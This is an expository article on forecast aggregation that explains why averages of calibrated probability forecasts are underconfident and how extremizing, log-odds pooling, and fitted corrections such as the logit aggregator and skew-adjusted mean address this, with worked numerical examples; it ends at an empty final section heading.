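# Why averaged probability forecasts are underconfident, and how to correct them by extremizing

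## Why the average of calibrated forecasts is too cautious

People often have several probability forecasts for the same event, such as rain tomorrow, from different experts or statistical models. The most common way to combine them is to average them. The average tends to be too cautious, even when each forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Events with an average forecast of 80%, for example, typically happen more than 80% of the time. The usual remedy is extremizing, which means moving the combined forecast away from a reference point such as 50%.

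A forecaster is calibrated if the events to which she gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time. For example, it rains on 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance of rain. The base rate is how often events of that kind happen overall. Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, point out that someone who always reports the base rate may be perfectly calibrated and still be no help to a person making a decision. Such a forecaster lacks sharpness, which is how far forecasts lie from the base rate.

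The Brier score rewards both qualities. It is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, averaged over many forecasts, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A weighted average of several forecasters' probabilities is called a linear pool, which the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces back at least to a 1961 paper by Stone.

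### Two forecasters who both say 80%

Two forecasters are predicting an event with a base rate of 50%. Each has a signal that is right 80% of the time, and the two signals err independently of each other, whether or not the event happens. Each forecaster therefore says 80% or 20% and is calibrated.

Now suppose both forecasters say 80%. In 100 cases where the event happens, both signals point to it in 64. In 100 cases where it does not, both point to it in 4. So when both forecasters say 80%, the event happens in 64 of every 68 cases, or about 94%, while the average of their forecasts is still 80%.

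| The two forecasts | Share of cases | Average | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 80% | 34% | 80% | 94% |
| One 80%, one 20% | 32% | 50% | 50% |
| Both 20% | 34% | 20% | 6% |

The average is underconfident, meaning that it lies closer to the base rate than the outcomes warrant. Suppose two forecasters each give 80%, going no higher because of what they do not know. Each has information that would fill in some of what the other is missing, but the average of their forecasts is still 80%. In *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, Satopää describes two doctors who each give a 0.9 probability that a patient is healthy, one after reading an MRI scan and the other after reading a blood test. Someone who had read both would give a probability above 0.9. A median or a trimmed mean of the doctors' forecasts cannot exceed 0.9, because both always lie between the lowest and highest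 forecasts.

The correction is simple in log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), which is 0 at 50%, positive above and negative below. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. A forecast of 80% has log odds of 1.39, and two such signals add up to 2.77, which converts back to 16/17. Doubling the log odds of the average gives the right forecast in every row of the table, including the middle one, where the average of 50% has log odds of 0 and so does not change. The multiplier is called the extremizing factor, and it equals 2 here because there are two signals, they are independent and the base rate is 50%.

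The expected Brier score is 0.160 for either forecaster alone, 0.131 for the average and 0.118 for the best combination, so averaging achieves about two thirds of the possible improvement.

### The theorem of 2010

In *Combining probability forecasts* (2010), Ranjan and Gneiting proved that the example illustrates a general result. Their theorem applies when two or more calibrated forecasters' probabilities are combined in a linear pool, with positive weights that are fixed beforehand and sum to 1. At least two of the forecasters must have a positive probability of giving different numbers. The theorem holds however the forecasts depend on one another, so the forecasters may share nearly all their evidence or none of it. According to Satopää's history of the problem, Dawid and colleagues had obtained a similar result for two forecasters in 1995.

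Under these conditions the pool is uncalibrated. It is also less sharp than its recalibrated version, which replaces each pooled forecast p with the frequency q at which events happen when the pooled forecast is p. The recalibrated version has a better expected score under every strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score only by reporting the probability she actually holds.

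The proof rests on one identity. Let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, let pᵢ be the forecasts and wᵢ their weights, and let p be the pool, the sum of all the wᵢpᵢ. Writing E for the expected value,

E(Y − p)² = E[p(1 − p)] − Σ wᵢwⱼ E(pᵢ − pⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs i, j, so that each pair of forecasters counts twice.

We can derive it by expanding the left side, which becomes E[Y] − 2E[Yp] + E[p²] because Y is 0 or 1 and so Y² = Y. Calibration implies that E[Y] = E[pᵢ] and E[Ypᵢ] = E[pᵢ²] for every forecaster. Taking the weighted average over forecasters gives E[Y] = E[p] and E[Yp] = Σ wᵢE[pᵢ²]. Substituting these into the expansion gives E[p(1 − p)] − 2(Σ wᵢE[pᵢ²] − E[p²]). The bracket is the expected spread of the forecasts around their average, which equals half of the double sum.

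A calibrated forecast p has an expected Brier score of E[p(1 − p)], because an event with probability p produces an average squared error of p(1 − p). The pool's expected score is lower than this formula gives for its own probabilities, and the difference is the double sum, which is positive if any two forecasters sometimes disagree. The pool therefore cannot be calibrated. It is underconfident, because it scores better than its own probabilities imply.

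This holds in the example. The forecasters disagree in 32% of cases, by 0.6 each time, so the expected squared difference is 0.32 × 0.36 = 0.1152. Each of the two ordered pairs has weight ¼, so the double sum is 2 × ¼ × 0.1152 = 0.0576. E[p(1 − p)] is 0.68 × 0.16 + 0.32 × 0.25 = 0.1888. Subtracting the double sum gives 0.1312, the score of the average.

The average p is also less sharp than its recalibrated version q. The covariance of q with p equals the covariance of Y with p, which is Σ wᵢVar(pᵢ), and this exceeds Var(p) whenever forecasters sometimes differ. A covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations, so q must vary more than p. Both have the base rate as their mean, so q lies farther from it in mean square. In the example, the mean squared distance from the base rate is 0.061 for p, 0.132 for q, and 0.09 for each forecaster alone, so the average is less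 sharp than either forecaster. Satopää shows that a linear pool of calibrated forecasts always varies less than the most variable forecast in it.

The claim about scoring rules follows from the definition of a strictly proper rule. When the pooled forecast is p, the event has probability q, so forecasting q gives the best expected score. Since q differs from p with positive probability, forecasting q scores strictly better on average than forecasting p.

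### Why averages still beat most individuals

Averaging is still useful despite this. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, uses an identity that has been known for decades for the Brier score. The pool's score equals the weighted average of its members' scores minus their disagreement D, which is the sum of wᵢwⱼ(pᵢ − pⱼ)² with each pair counted once. This holds for any outcome, whether or not the forecasters are calibrated, so a pool never scores worse than its average member. If the members are about equally skilled, the pool will beat most of them over time, and often all of them. It can still lose to an outstanding member, and a few very bad forecasters can make it score worse than many of the rest.

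In the example the expected disagreement is 0.0288, and 0.160 − 0.0288 is again 0.1312. The score that the average's own probabilities imply is 0.160 + 0.0288, or 0.1888. Disagreement makes the average more accurate but also less confident, so its implied score exceeds its actual score by twice the expected disagreement. Krüger proves this for a large family of scoring rules under a weaker premise than calibration, namely that each forecaster's actual score matches, on average, the score that her own forecasts imply.

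A plain average can leave a good deal more information unused than it does in the 80% example. Ranjan and Gneiting simulated an event that depends on two independent sources of information. *Combining predictive distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2013) describes the general form of this set-up, in which the sources are two normally distributed quantities, ω₁ and ω₂, and the event has probability Φ(ω₁ + ω₂), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Each forecaster sees one quantity and reports the correct probability given that quantity alone. The one who sees ω₁ reports Φ(ω₁/√(1 + σ₂²)), where σ₂² is the variance of ω₂. The division accounts for her uncertainty about ω₂, so the more ω₂ varies, the closer she stays to 50%.

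Suppose the quantities ω₁ and ω₂ both have mean zero, with variances of 1 and 2 respectively. The expected Brier score is then 0.167 for the better forecaster (who sees ω₂), 0.157 for the equal-weighted average, and 0.115 for the best possible forecast (which uses both quantities). Averaging therefore closes only about a fifth of the gap between the better forecaster and the best possible forecast. The rest could in principle be closed, because anyone who knows the set-up can infer each quantity from the forecast based on it.

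### Away from the base rate, and only on average

The theorem shows that an average of calibrated forecasts is too close to the base rate. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2016) instead calls such averages "too close to 1/2" and describes extremizing as pushing them toward whichever of 0% and 100% is nearer. The two descriptions agree only when the base rate is near 50%, so the theorem does not justify pushing every average that way.

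*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) uses the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% forecast because it is further from the base rate. Suppose two calibrated forecasts are both 30% and are based on evidence that is independent given the outcome. Each forecast is triple the base rate, and combining their evidence gives a probability of about 62%. Pushing their 30% average toward 0%, the nearer extreme, would lower the forecast, but it should more than double.

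Guo and colleagues illustrate the same point with forecasters who disagree. Over 90 days, one expert gives a 1/3 chance of rain for the first 60 days and 2/3 for the last 30. The other gives 2/3 for the first 30 days and 1/3 for the last 60. If both are calibrated, the chance of rain must be 2/3 in the first 30 days, zero in the middle 30, and 2/3 in the last 30. The average of their forecasts is only 1/2 in the first and last 30 days. A correction that moves forecasts away from 50% leaves that average unchanged, while one that moves them away from the base rate of 4/9 raises it toward the true 2/3.

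The underconfidence is also an average over cases, so an individual averaged forecast may not be underconfident. In an example from Satopää, two forecasters estimate the probability that a fair die lands on an even number. One learns only whether the roll is a 1, and says 0 if it is and 3/5 otherwise. The other learns only whether it is a 6, and says 1 if it is and 2/5 otherwise. On a roll of 2, 3, 4 or 5, they say 3/5 and 2/5, and the average of 1/2 is exactly right. The average is underconfident only on the other two rolls. It is 1/5 on a 1, when the correct answer is 0, and 4/5 on a 6, when the correct answer is 1.

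The theorem also doesn't determine the size of the correction, which depends on information overlap, the share of their evidence that the forecasters hold in common. Recalibration is limited too, because it can use only the information in the pooled forecast. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) consider two experts who each see one random bit and must forecast the probability that the bits differ. The two bits together determine the answer, but each expert alone can only forecast 1/2, and no adjustment to two forecasts of 1/2 can recover it.

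### Overconfident forecasters and full distributions

Everything so far assumes calibrated forecasters, but real ones are often overconfident. Hora (2004), in *Probability Judgments for Continuous Quantities*, studied experts who give a whole distribution for an unknown quantity. He showed that a linear combination of well-calibrated distributions can only reduce calibration, but that an equal-weighted average of overconfident experts can be better calibrated than the experts are individually. In data from training exercises, calibration improved quickly as the number of experts rose from one to five or six, but little after that. The caution that averaging adds cancels some of the experts' overconfidence, so extremizing the average could undo the benefit.

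Gneiting and Ranjan brought these results together in 2013. They proved that a linear pool of distinct calibrated forecasts is overdispersed for any real-valued outcome, including yes-or-no events as a special case, so outcomes fall near the middle of the pooled distribution too often and its prediction intervals are too wide on average. More generally, the pool is at least as dispersed as its least dispersed member. They think this partly explains why the linear pool has long worked well in practice, where the distributions being pooled are often too narrow.

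## What decides how large the correction should be

The 2010 theorem proves that an average of calibrated forecasts needs a correction, but it doesn't give the size of that correction. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) traces the need to two causes: random error in the forecasters' numbers, and evidence that each forecaster lacks but others in the group have. How much each cause matters varies from group to group.

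### Random error and missing evidence

Probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1, so near either end an error has more room on one side than on the other. Suppose the evidence warrants a forecast of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. One forecaster reports that, another overstates the odds by a factor of four and reports 97%, and a third understates them by the same factor and reports 69%. The upward error is 7 points and the downward error is 21, so the mean is only 85.5%. Around 50%, the same two errors would cancel out.

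The median of the three forecasts is still 90%, because it doesn't depend on how far the other two are from it. The mean of their log odds is also 90%, since the two errors are equal on that scale. Baron and colleagues say only that the mean of log odds "arguably" avoids the problem, and real errors may well be lopsided on that scale too.

Missing evidence affects all three kinds of average, because each forecaster is cautious about what she has not seen, and averaging preserves that caution. When the two doctors from the previous section both say 90%, the mean, the median and the mean of log odds are all 90%.

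Comparing the mean with the median can therefore help separate the two causes. Suppose the three forecasters above had different evidence, which together warranted 98.8%. The median of 90% would need an extremizing factor of 2 to reach 98.8%, and the mean of 85.5% would need about 2.5. The factor of 2 corrects for missing evidence, and the increase to 2.5 corrects for random error. The separation is imperfect because differences in evidence also spread forecasts out, which pulls the mean toward 50% just as random error does.

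Experts probably need less correction than novices, because both causes of underconfidence should affect them less. An expert who has seen most of the relevant evidence has little ignorance to allow for, and she probably makes smaller random errors too. Satopää and colleagues report that in a large forecasting tournament, groups that rated their own expertise more highly appeared to need less extremizing.

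### How the overlap in evidence sets the size

It may be impossible to tell from the forecasts alone how much correction they need. Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, flips it and gets heads. A forecaster who sees this should give a 2/3 chance that the coin is two-headed. If two forecasters both say 2/3 after seeing the same flip, the right combined forecast is still 2/3. But if they saw separate flips of the coin and both landed heads, the combined forecast should be 4/5.

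Their partial information model extends this to any degree of overlap. It represents the evidence as a large pool of small, independent pieces, some favoring the event and some opposing it. The event happens if the pieces add up to a positive total, and the base rate is 50%. Each forecaster sees her own part of the pool. If the pieces in it add up to x, she correctly reports a probability of Φ(x/√(1 − δ)), where δ is the fraction of the pool she sees and Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

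Suppose that n forecasters each see a fraction δ of the pool, and any two of them have a proportion λ of their evidence in common. The size of the correction depends mainly on

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)λ)

which works like an effective number of independent forecasters. It equals n when they share nothing and 1 when they share everything. The best combination converts each forecast to Φ⁻¹(p), averages the results, multiplies by m√((1 − δ)/(1 − mδ)) and converts back. The Φ⁻¹ scale is 0 at 50% and behaves much like log odds, so the multiplier plays the role of an extremizing factor. The table shows its value when each forecaster sees 5% of the pool.

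| Evidence any two forecasters share | Factor for 2 forecasters | Factor for 10 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 13.8 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| All | 1 | 1 |

In a big group, even a little shared evidence greatly reduces the correction needed. Ten forecasters who share a tenth of their evidence need less than half the correction of ten who share none. If forecasters share half their evidence, the factor never exceeds 2.1, however many there are.

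When everyone has the same evidence, the average needs no correction. Satopää gives the example of a country fair in 1906 where 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. They had all looked at the same animal, and their average guess was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight.

In the model, experts do not necessarily need less correction. For a given proportion of overlap, the factor rises with the amount each forecaster knows, so Satopää and colleagues list subject-matter expertise among the things that should increase extremizing. But people who know most of what there is to know inevitably share much of it, which lowers the factor. Two forecasters who each see half the pool of information and share half of what they see need a factor of 1.6. If they each see 90% of it and share 95% of that, they need only 1.2. Satopää and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why teams of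 top forecasters, who are knowledgeable and work together, often need little or no extremizing.

The right extremizing factor varies from event to event, even when the overlap in the forecasters' evidence is known. Satopää and colleagues compared the average on the Φ⁻¹ scale with the forecast of someone who had all the group's evidence. The factor that would turn the average into that forecast can fall below 1, but they proved that it exceeds 1 more than half the time if the forecasters have unequal amounts of evidence. In that case, extremizing slightly is more likely to help than to hurt.

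### Why the best forecast can lie outside the range

Medians, trimmed means, geometric means and the mean of log odds always stay between the lowest and highest forecasts. Satopää proved that if a rule stays strictly between those two whenever forecasters disagree, it cannot be efficient, meaning that it cannot use all the information the forecasts reveal. His theorem requires that the forecasters are calibrated, that each has a finite set of information, and that at least two of them sometimes disagree.

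The proof starts with the highest probability that any forecaster ever gives, say 95%. The forecaster who gives it is calibrated, so the event happens in 95% of the cases where she says 95%, and an efficient combination must also average 95% over those cases. The combination stays within the range of the forecasts, so it can never exceed 95% and must equal 95% in all of them. But a rule that stays strictly within the range gives less than 95% whenever someone else disagrees, so everyone must say 95% whenever she does. The same argument then applies to the next highest probability, and so on down, which shows that the forecasters never disagree. The information must be finite for this process to reach the end.

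The theorem does not imply that the best forecast always lies outside the range. It never does in the die example from the previous section, but it sometimes equals the lowest or highest forecast, which these rules do not allow.

### Which way to push

When the forecasters' evidence is independent given the outcome, the log odds of their forecasts add up, with an adjustment for the base rate:

log odds of the combination = sum of the forecasters' log odds − (n − 1) × log odds of the base rate

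Each forecast already includes the base rate, so the sum of n forecasts counts it n times, and subtracting it n − 1 times leaves it counted once. With a base rate of 50%, there is nothing to subtract. This rule assumes a different kind of independence from the partial information model with no overlap, where the separate parts of the pool jointly determine the outcome, so the table's factors are 2.1 and 13.8 rather than exactly 2 and 10.

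In the previous section's rain example, two forecasters each give 30% and the base rate is 10%. Each forecaster's evidence has raised the log odds by 1.35, from −2.20 to −0.85. Adding both increases to the base rate's log odds gives 0.50, or about 62%. Extremizing the 30% average away from 50% with a factor of 2 gives log odds of −1.69, or about 16%. That would be correct if the base rate were 50%. Here it is worse than no correction, with an expected Brier score of 0.45 compared with 0.34 for the plain average.

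*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) accordingly defines extremizing as a move away from the base rate. Correcting for random error, however, means moving the average away from 50%, because random error pulls it toward 50% whatever the base rate is. In the 30% example, correcting for missing evidence would raise the average and correcting for random error would lower it, so a single push away from either point can't correct for both.

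People find the effect of a low base rate hard to see. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, asked about a genetic trait that 1% of newborns have. The trait is present in 70% of newborns who test positive on one test and in 20% of those who test positive on a second, independent test. A newborn who tests positive on both has a 98.3% chance of having the trait. In surveys with questions of this kind, only a small minority reached the right conclusion. A common approach was to average the two figures, which gives 45%.

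### When to move the average inward

Sometimes the average is already too far from the base rate. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2022) examines when this happens. An earlier version of the paper, *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, sets out a model in which everyone knows the base rate and each expert has some private data. The experts may also share data that the person combining their forecasts has not seen.

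In one of their examples, about loan defaults, every default rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely at first, so the base rate is 50%. Two experts then each see two past loans. An expert who saw two defaults gives the next loan a 75% chance of default, and one who saw a single default gives it 50%. The best combined forecast depends on whether the experts saw four separate loans or had one in common.

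| The two forecasts | Average | Best forecast, separate loans | Best forecast, one loan in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% and 75% | 75% | 83% | 80% |
| 75% and 50% | 62.5% | 67% | 60% |

Sharing a loan reduces the correction in the first row and reverses it in the second. In the second row, the shared loan must be a default, because every loan the first expert saw defaulted. The experts therefore saw three loans together, two of which defaulted. The shared default raised both forecasts, so their average gives it too much weight.

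Averaging does not always overcount shared evidence, though. Satopää describes two experts predicting a quantity that is the sum of independent pieces of evidence. Their average gives shared evidence the right weight, but gives each expert's private evidence only half the weight it should have. If the shared piece and the two private pieces are equally informative, the best weighted sum gives each forecast a weight of 2/3 instead of 1/2, which overcounts the shared evidence but brings the private evidence closer to its correct weight.

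An average can also need an inward correction when the experts share no evidence, especially if their forecasts fall on opposite sides of the base rate. Suppose the base rate is 10% and two forecasters with independent evidence say 30% and 3%. In log odds, their evidence is almost equally strong in opposite directions, so the right combination is about 11%. The average is 16.5%, because 30% is 20 points above the base rate while 3% is only 7 points below it.

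Lichtendahl and colleagues found this pattern in several public data sets. Their method anti-extremized in 18% to 73% of cases, and did so much more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate. They count a combined forecast as anti-extremized if it is closer to the base rate than the average forecast is, or if it is on the opposite side of the base rate from the average.

The earlier version of the paper gives details for two data sets, each with forecasts from three statistical models. One covered about 1.06 million home loans, of which 8.5% defaulted, and the other covered 72,983 used cars, of which 12.3% were defective. The method anti-extremized about a fifth of the time on each. The table compares log scores, which average the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better.

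| Method | Loans | Used cars |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.2347 | 0.2966 |
| Best single model | 0.2337 | 0.2946 |
| Weighted average with fitted weights | 0.2330 | 0.2932 |
| Log odds extremized away from 50% | 0.2329 | 0.2928 |
| Lichtendahl and colleagues' method | 0.2327 | 0.2925 |

Their method came first on both, but its lead over ordinary log-odds extremizing was tiny, and they had chosen one of its settings to minimize these same scores, which favors it slightly. The results support anti-extremizing in some cases, but they are weak evidence that a more elaborate method is worth the extra effort. The forecasts also came from statistical models. The researchers left human forecasts, which may be poorly calibrated, to later work.

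### How overconfidence changes the answer

If forecasters are overconfident, their average may need no correction, or may need to move toward 50%. For the two calibrated forecasters from the previous section who say 80% or 20%, the right factor is 2. If each instead doubles the log odds that her evidence warrants, she says 94% where she should say 80%. When both say 94%, the event happens 94% of the time, so the average needs no correction. If they triple their log odds, they say 98.5%, and the average needs a factor of 2/3 to bring it down to 94%. In general, if each overstates her log odds by a factor c, the right extremizing factor is 2/c.

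Neglecting the base rate can have the same effect. Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease and two doctors each use an independent test that is right 80% of the time. After a positive result, each should say 31%. If both ignore the base rate and say 80%, their average is also 80%, but the true probability after two positive tests is 64%. Applying the log-odds rule to their forecasts would give 99%, a much larger error, because the rule removes a base rate the doctors never included. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* recommends recalibrating such forecasters individually before combining them.

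### What to ask about a group

Before correcting a group's average, it helps to ask what evidence its members share. Colleagues who read and discuss the same reports share much of their evidence, as do models trained on the same data. Satopää and colleagues suggest estimating two forecasters' overlap from the correlation between their forecasts if both have answered a long series of questions.

The correction also depends on the base rate and on whether the forecasts all lie on the same side of it. Neyman and Roughgarden studied experts whose signals each add less when others are already known. They proved that moving the average away from a known base rate by a constant factor gives a substantially better performance guarantee than any method can give without knowing the base rate. But for unusual events, people may disagree about which past cases to count, and the answer can be sensitive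 to that choice. Two independent forecasts of 30% combine to 62% if the base rate is 10%, but to 42% if it is 20%.

The size of the correction also depends on how confident the members are compared with how often they are right. If events they give a 90% chance happen only 80% of the time, they overstate their log odds by a factor of about 1.6, which would reduce an extremizing factor of 2 to about 1.3. Overconfidence is hard to judge without a track record, and a factor borrowed from another group will be wrong if that group was more or less overconfident.

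## Choosing and fitting a correction

Anyone correcting an average must choose which average to start from, which transformation to apply, and how strong to make it. Suppose five forecasters give an event chances of 60%, 70%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The table shows three averages of these forecasts and the effect of extremizing each by √3 (about 1.73) and by 2.

| Average | No correction | Factor √3 | Factor 2 |
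|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 70.0% | 81.3% | 84.5% |
| Mean of probabilities | 74.0% | 86.0% | 89.0% |
| Mean of log odds | 75.7% | 87.7% | 90.7% |

Here the extremizing factor matters much more than the choice between the two means. Averaging log odds instead of probabilities adds less than 2 points, while extremizing by a factor of 2 adds 15.

### What to average

Averaging log odds gives confident forecasts more influence than averaging probabilities does. On the log-odds scale, the step from 80% to 90% is almost twice as long as the step from 60% to 70%, so a forecast of 90% pulls the average up further.

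Whether to average probabilities or log odds depends partly on how the combined forecast will be scored. Neyman and Roughgarden, in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, match each proper scoring rule to its own way of averaging. The Brier score goes with the mean of probabilities, and the log score with the mean of log odds. Under its matching rule, each mean beats the forecasters' average score by the same amount whatever happens. For the five forecasts, that amount is 0.032 under the log score. The choice also depends on the forecasters' evidence. Frongillo, Monroe and colleagues (2025), in *Robust forecast aggregation via additional queries*, note that averaging probabilities tends to suit sources that repeat one another, while averaging log odds tends to suit independent ones.

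A forecast of 0% or 100% has infinite log odds, so a single one overrides everyone else's. People typically replace such forecasts with something like 1% and 99%, but Powell, Satopää and colleagues write in *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* that they know of no principled way to choose the limit. The choice can noticeably change the result. If a sixth forecaster joins the five and says 100%, the mean of log odds corresponds to a probability of 84.7% with a limit of 99% and 89.1% with a limit of 99.9%. Powell and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging the probabilities first, which gives 78.3% here, and then extremizing the result.

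The order of the steps can also matter. Doubling the log odds of each of the five forecasts and then averaging the probabilities gives 86.2%, while averaging first and then doubling the log odds gives 89.0%. If you average the log odds instead of the probabilities, the order makes no difference, as long as every forecast's log odds are multiplied by the same factor.

### The power formula and the beta transform

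The most common transformation is the power formula, which Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, credit to a 1978 paper by Karmarkar. It replaces a probability p with

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

The chance that the event does not happen becomes (1 − p)ᵃ divided by the same denominator. Dividing the chance that it happens by the chance that it does not gives odds of (p/(1 − p))ᵃ, whose logarithm is a times the log odds of p. The power formula is therefore the same as extremizing by a factor a. With a = 2, it turns 74% into 0.5476/(0.5476 + 0.0676), or 89.0%. It leaves 0%, 50% and 100% unchanged, and it treats an event and its opposite alike, so 26% becomes 11.0%.

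Ranjan and Gneiting proposed a different curve, the beta-transformed linear pool, in the 2010 paper that contains their theorem. They pass the linear pool through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters. If both parameters equal 1, the forecast stays the same. If they are equal and above 1, the curve moves forecasts away from 50%. For example, setting both to 1.5 would raise the five forecasters' mean from 74% to 79%, the same change that an extremizing factor of about 1.3 would produce.

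### Fitting the factor to past questions

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, derived their correction from a model of how forecasters go wrong. Let L be the log odds that the evidence warrants. Forecaster i reports log odds of

xᵢ = L/a + eᵢ

where a is the same for everyone and the errors eᵢ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. If a is above 1, everyone's log odds are too close to zero by the same proportion, and individual errors scatter the reports around that value. Averaging cancels much of the scatter but none of the shared bias. The best estimate of L is therefore a times x̄, the mean of the reported log odds, and the combined forecast is

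q = 1 / (1 + e^(−a x̄))

This is the logit aggregator, which extremizes the mean of the log odds by a factor a. Moss (2023), in *Extremizing with the logistic model*, reaches the same formula with logistic errors, so the errors need not be normal. The bias does have to be proportional, because if everyone understated the log odds by a fixed amount, the remedy would be to add a constant.

The forecasts on a single question cannot reveal a, because they carry information only about the ratio L/a. Estimating it requires past questions with known outcomes. For question k, let yₖ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, and let qₖ be the extremized forecast. The maximum likelihood estimate is the value of a that maximizes

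Σ [yₖ ln qₖ + (1 − yₖ) ln(1 − qₖ)]

which is the same as minimizing the log score. Any program for logistic regression can find it, with the outcome as the response, the mean log odds as the only predictor and no intercept.

Suppose that on each of 100 past questions the mean of log odds gave one side a 75.7% chance, as in the example, and that this side was right 90 times. The estimated factor is then the log odds of 90% divided by the log odds of 75.7%, which is 2.20/1.14, or 1.93.

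Satopää and colleagues tested the aggregator on more than 1,300 experts' forecasts of 69 geopolitical events and found it more accurate than several widely used methods. They also argue that having only one parameter makes a method robust against overfitting, or fitting chance patterns in past data that will not recur.

Even one parameter is hard to estimate from a few questions. If the favored side has a 90% chance of winning each of 10 independent past questions, it will win all 10 about 35% of the time. The likelihood then keeps rising as the factor grows, so there is no finite estimate. The favored side will win 8 about 19% of the time, which gives a factor of 1.2. It will win 7 or fewer about 7% of the time, which gives a factor of 0.75 or less and would move forecasts toward 50% instead of away from it. With 100 independent questions, estimates will mostly fall between 1.4 and 2.5.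 Questions about related events provide less information, because their outcomes tend to go the same way.

Han and Budescu give an example from a European Central Bank survey. Two forecasters predicted the same year's inflation in the same quarter, but the factor that would have given the best score was 0.62 for one and 3.91 for the other.

Cross-validation shows whether a fitted correction is likely to work on new questions. Powell and colleagues divided their questions into ten parts, estimated the parameters on nine, scored the forecasts on the tenth, and repeated this until they had scored the forecasts on every part. If the fitted factor does no better than a factor of 1 in this test, there is little reason to use it.

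Even when the factor is well estimated, extremizing magnifies any random error left after averaging the forecasts. In the example, the mean of the log odds has a standard error of 0.31, which a factor of 2 doubles to 0.61. The range within one standard error of the corrected 90.7% runs from 84% to 95%.

### Adding an intercept or a skewness term

A more flexible correction also adds a constant b:

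log odds of the corrected forecast = a × log odds of the average + b

This is Platt scaling, and the power formula is the special case in which b = 0. The intercept allows extremizing away from a base rate other than 50%, with b = (1 − a) × log odds of the base rate. With a base rate of 20% and a factor of 2, b is 1.39, and extremizing the five forecasters' mean log odds gives a probability of 97.5% instead of 90.7%.

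An intercept can also correct forecasts that are consistently too high or too low. Powell and colleagues analyzed forecasts of whether 500 general knowledge statements were true. Half were true, but the mean forecast was above 50% for about three quarters of the statements, so the fitted intercept was negative. They suggest that the false statements sounded credible because the question writers made them by altering true ones.

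That intercept would make forecasts worse on questions without the same bias. Its sign also depends on how the questions are worded. If every question asked whether a statement was false, the intercept would have to be positive, but the factor would not change. An intercept is therefore safe only when new questions resemble the old ones in base rate and wording.

Powell and colleagues add a further term for cases in which a small minority knows something that the majority does not. Their skew-adjusted extremized mean is

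log odds of the combined forecast = a × log odds of the mean + b + c × ∛S

Here S measures how lopsided the forecasts are, as their skewness minus that of a beta distribution with the same mean and variance. The subtraction is needed because forecasts with a high mean have more room to spread downward than upward. The five forecasts have a skewness of 0.27 and the beta distribution has −0.48, so S is 0.75. It is positive because the 90% forecast stands out above the rest, although five forecasts are far too few to measure skewness reliably. The coefficient c comes from past questions and is positive if dissenting minorities tended to be right on them.

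They tested the method on 462 geopolitical events from the Good Judgment Project, a study of forecasting ability that ran from 2011 to 2015. About 500 people forecast each event. The mean Brier score was 0.098 for the plain mean, 0.061 for the extremized mean and 0.046 for the skew-adjusted version. The fitted factor rose from 3.4 to 4.8 with the skewness term included, because that term restrains the correction when an informed minority disagrees. The term can also move a forecast across 50%, which no extremizing factor can do by itself. The share of events with the combined forecast on the right side of 50% rose from 91% to 95%.

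The gain was smaller on the general knowledge statements, where the score fell from 0.107 for the extremized mean to 0.098. In both data sets the minority tended to be well informed. A group with a misinformed minority would need a negative c, so using the term is risky without past data from a similar group.

### Questions with three or more outcomes

When a question has several possible outcomes, correcting each one separately can give probabilities that do not add up to 1. Suppose one forecaster gives three outcomes 80%, 10% and 10%, and another gives them 40%, 30% and 30%. Averaging the log odds for each outcome gives 62.0%, 17.9% and 17.9%, a total of about 98%. Multiplying those averages by 2 to extremize them gives 72.7%, 4.5% and 4.5%, a total of about 82%. Dividing each probability by that total makes them add up to 1 and gives 88.9%, 5.6% and 5.6%.

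Rescaling does not solve another problem, which is that 50% is the wrong reference point. If three outcomes have chances of 45%, 27.5% and 27.5%, the power formula with a = 2 lowers the leading outcome to 40.1%, because it is below 50%. Han and Budescu instead move each probability away from 1/C, where C is the number of outcomes:

log[(C − 1)P* / (1 − P*)] = a × log[(C − 1)P / (1 − P)]

P is the original probability and P* the corrected one. With two outcomes, this is the power formula. In an example with three outcomes, it raises the most likely one from 45% to 57.2% and lowers the others to 22.3% each. The results add up to slightly more than 100%, so they need rescaling, which brings the most likely outcome down to 56.2%. For outcomes with a natural order, such as ranges of inflation, Han and Budescu apply the formula to cumulative probabilities, which makes the rescaling unnecessary.

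### Choosing a factor without past data

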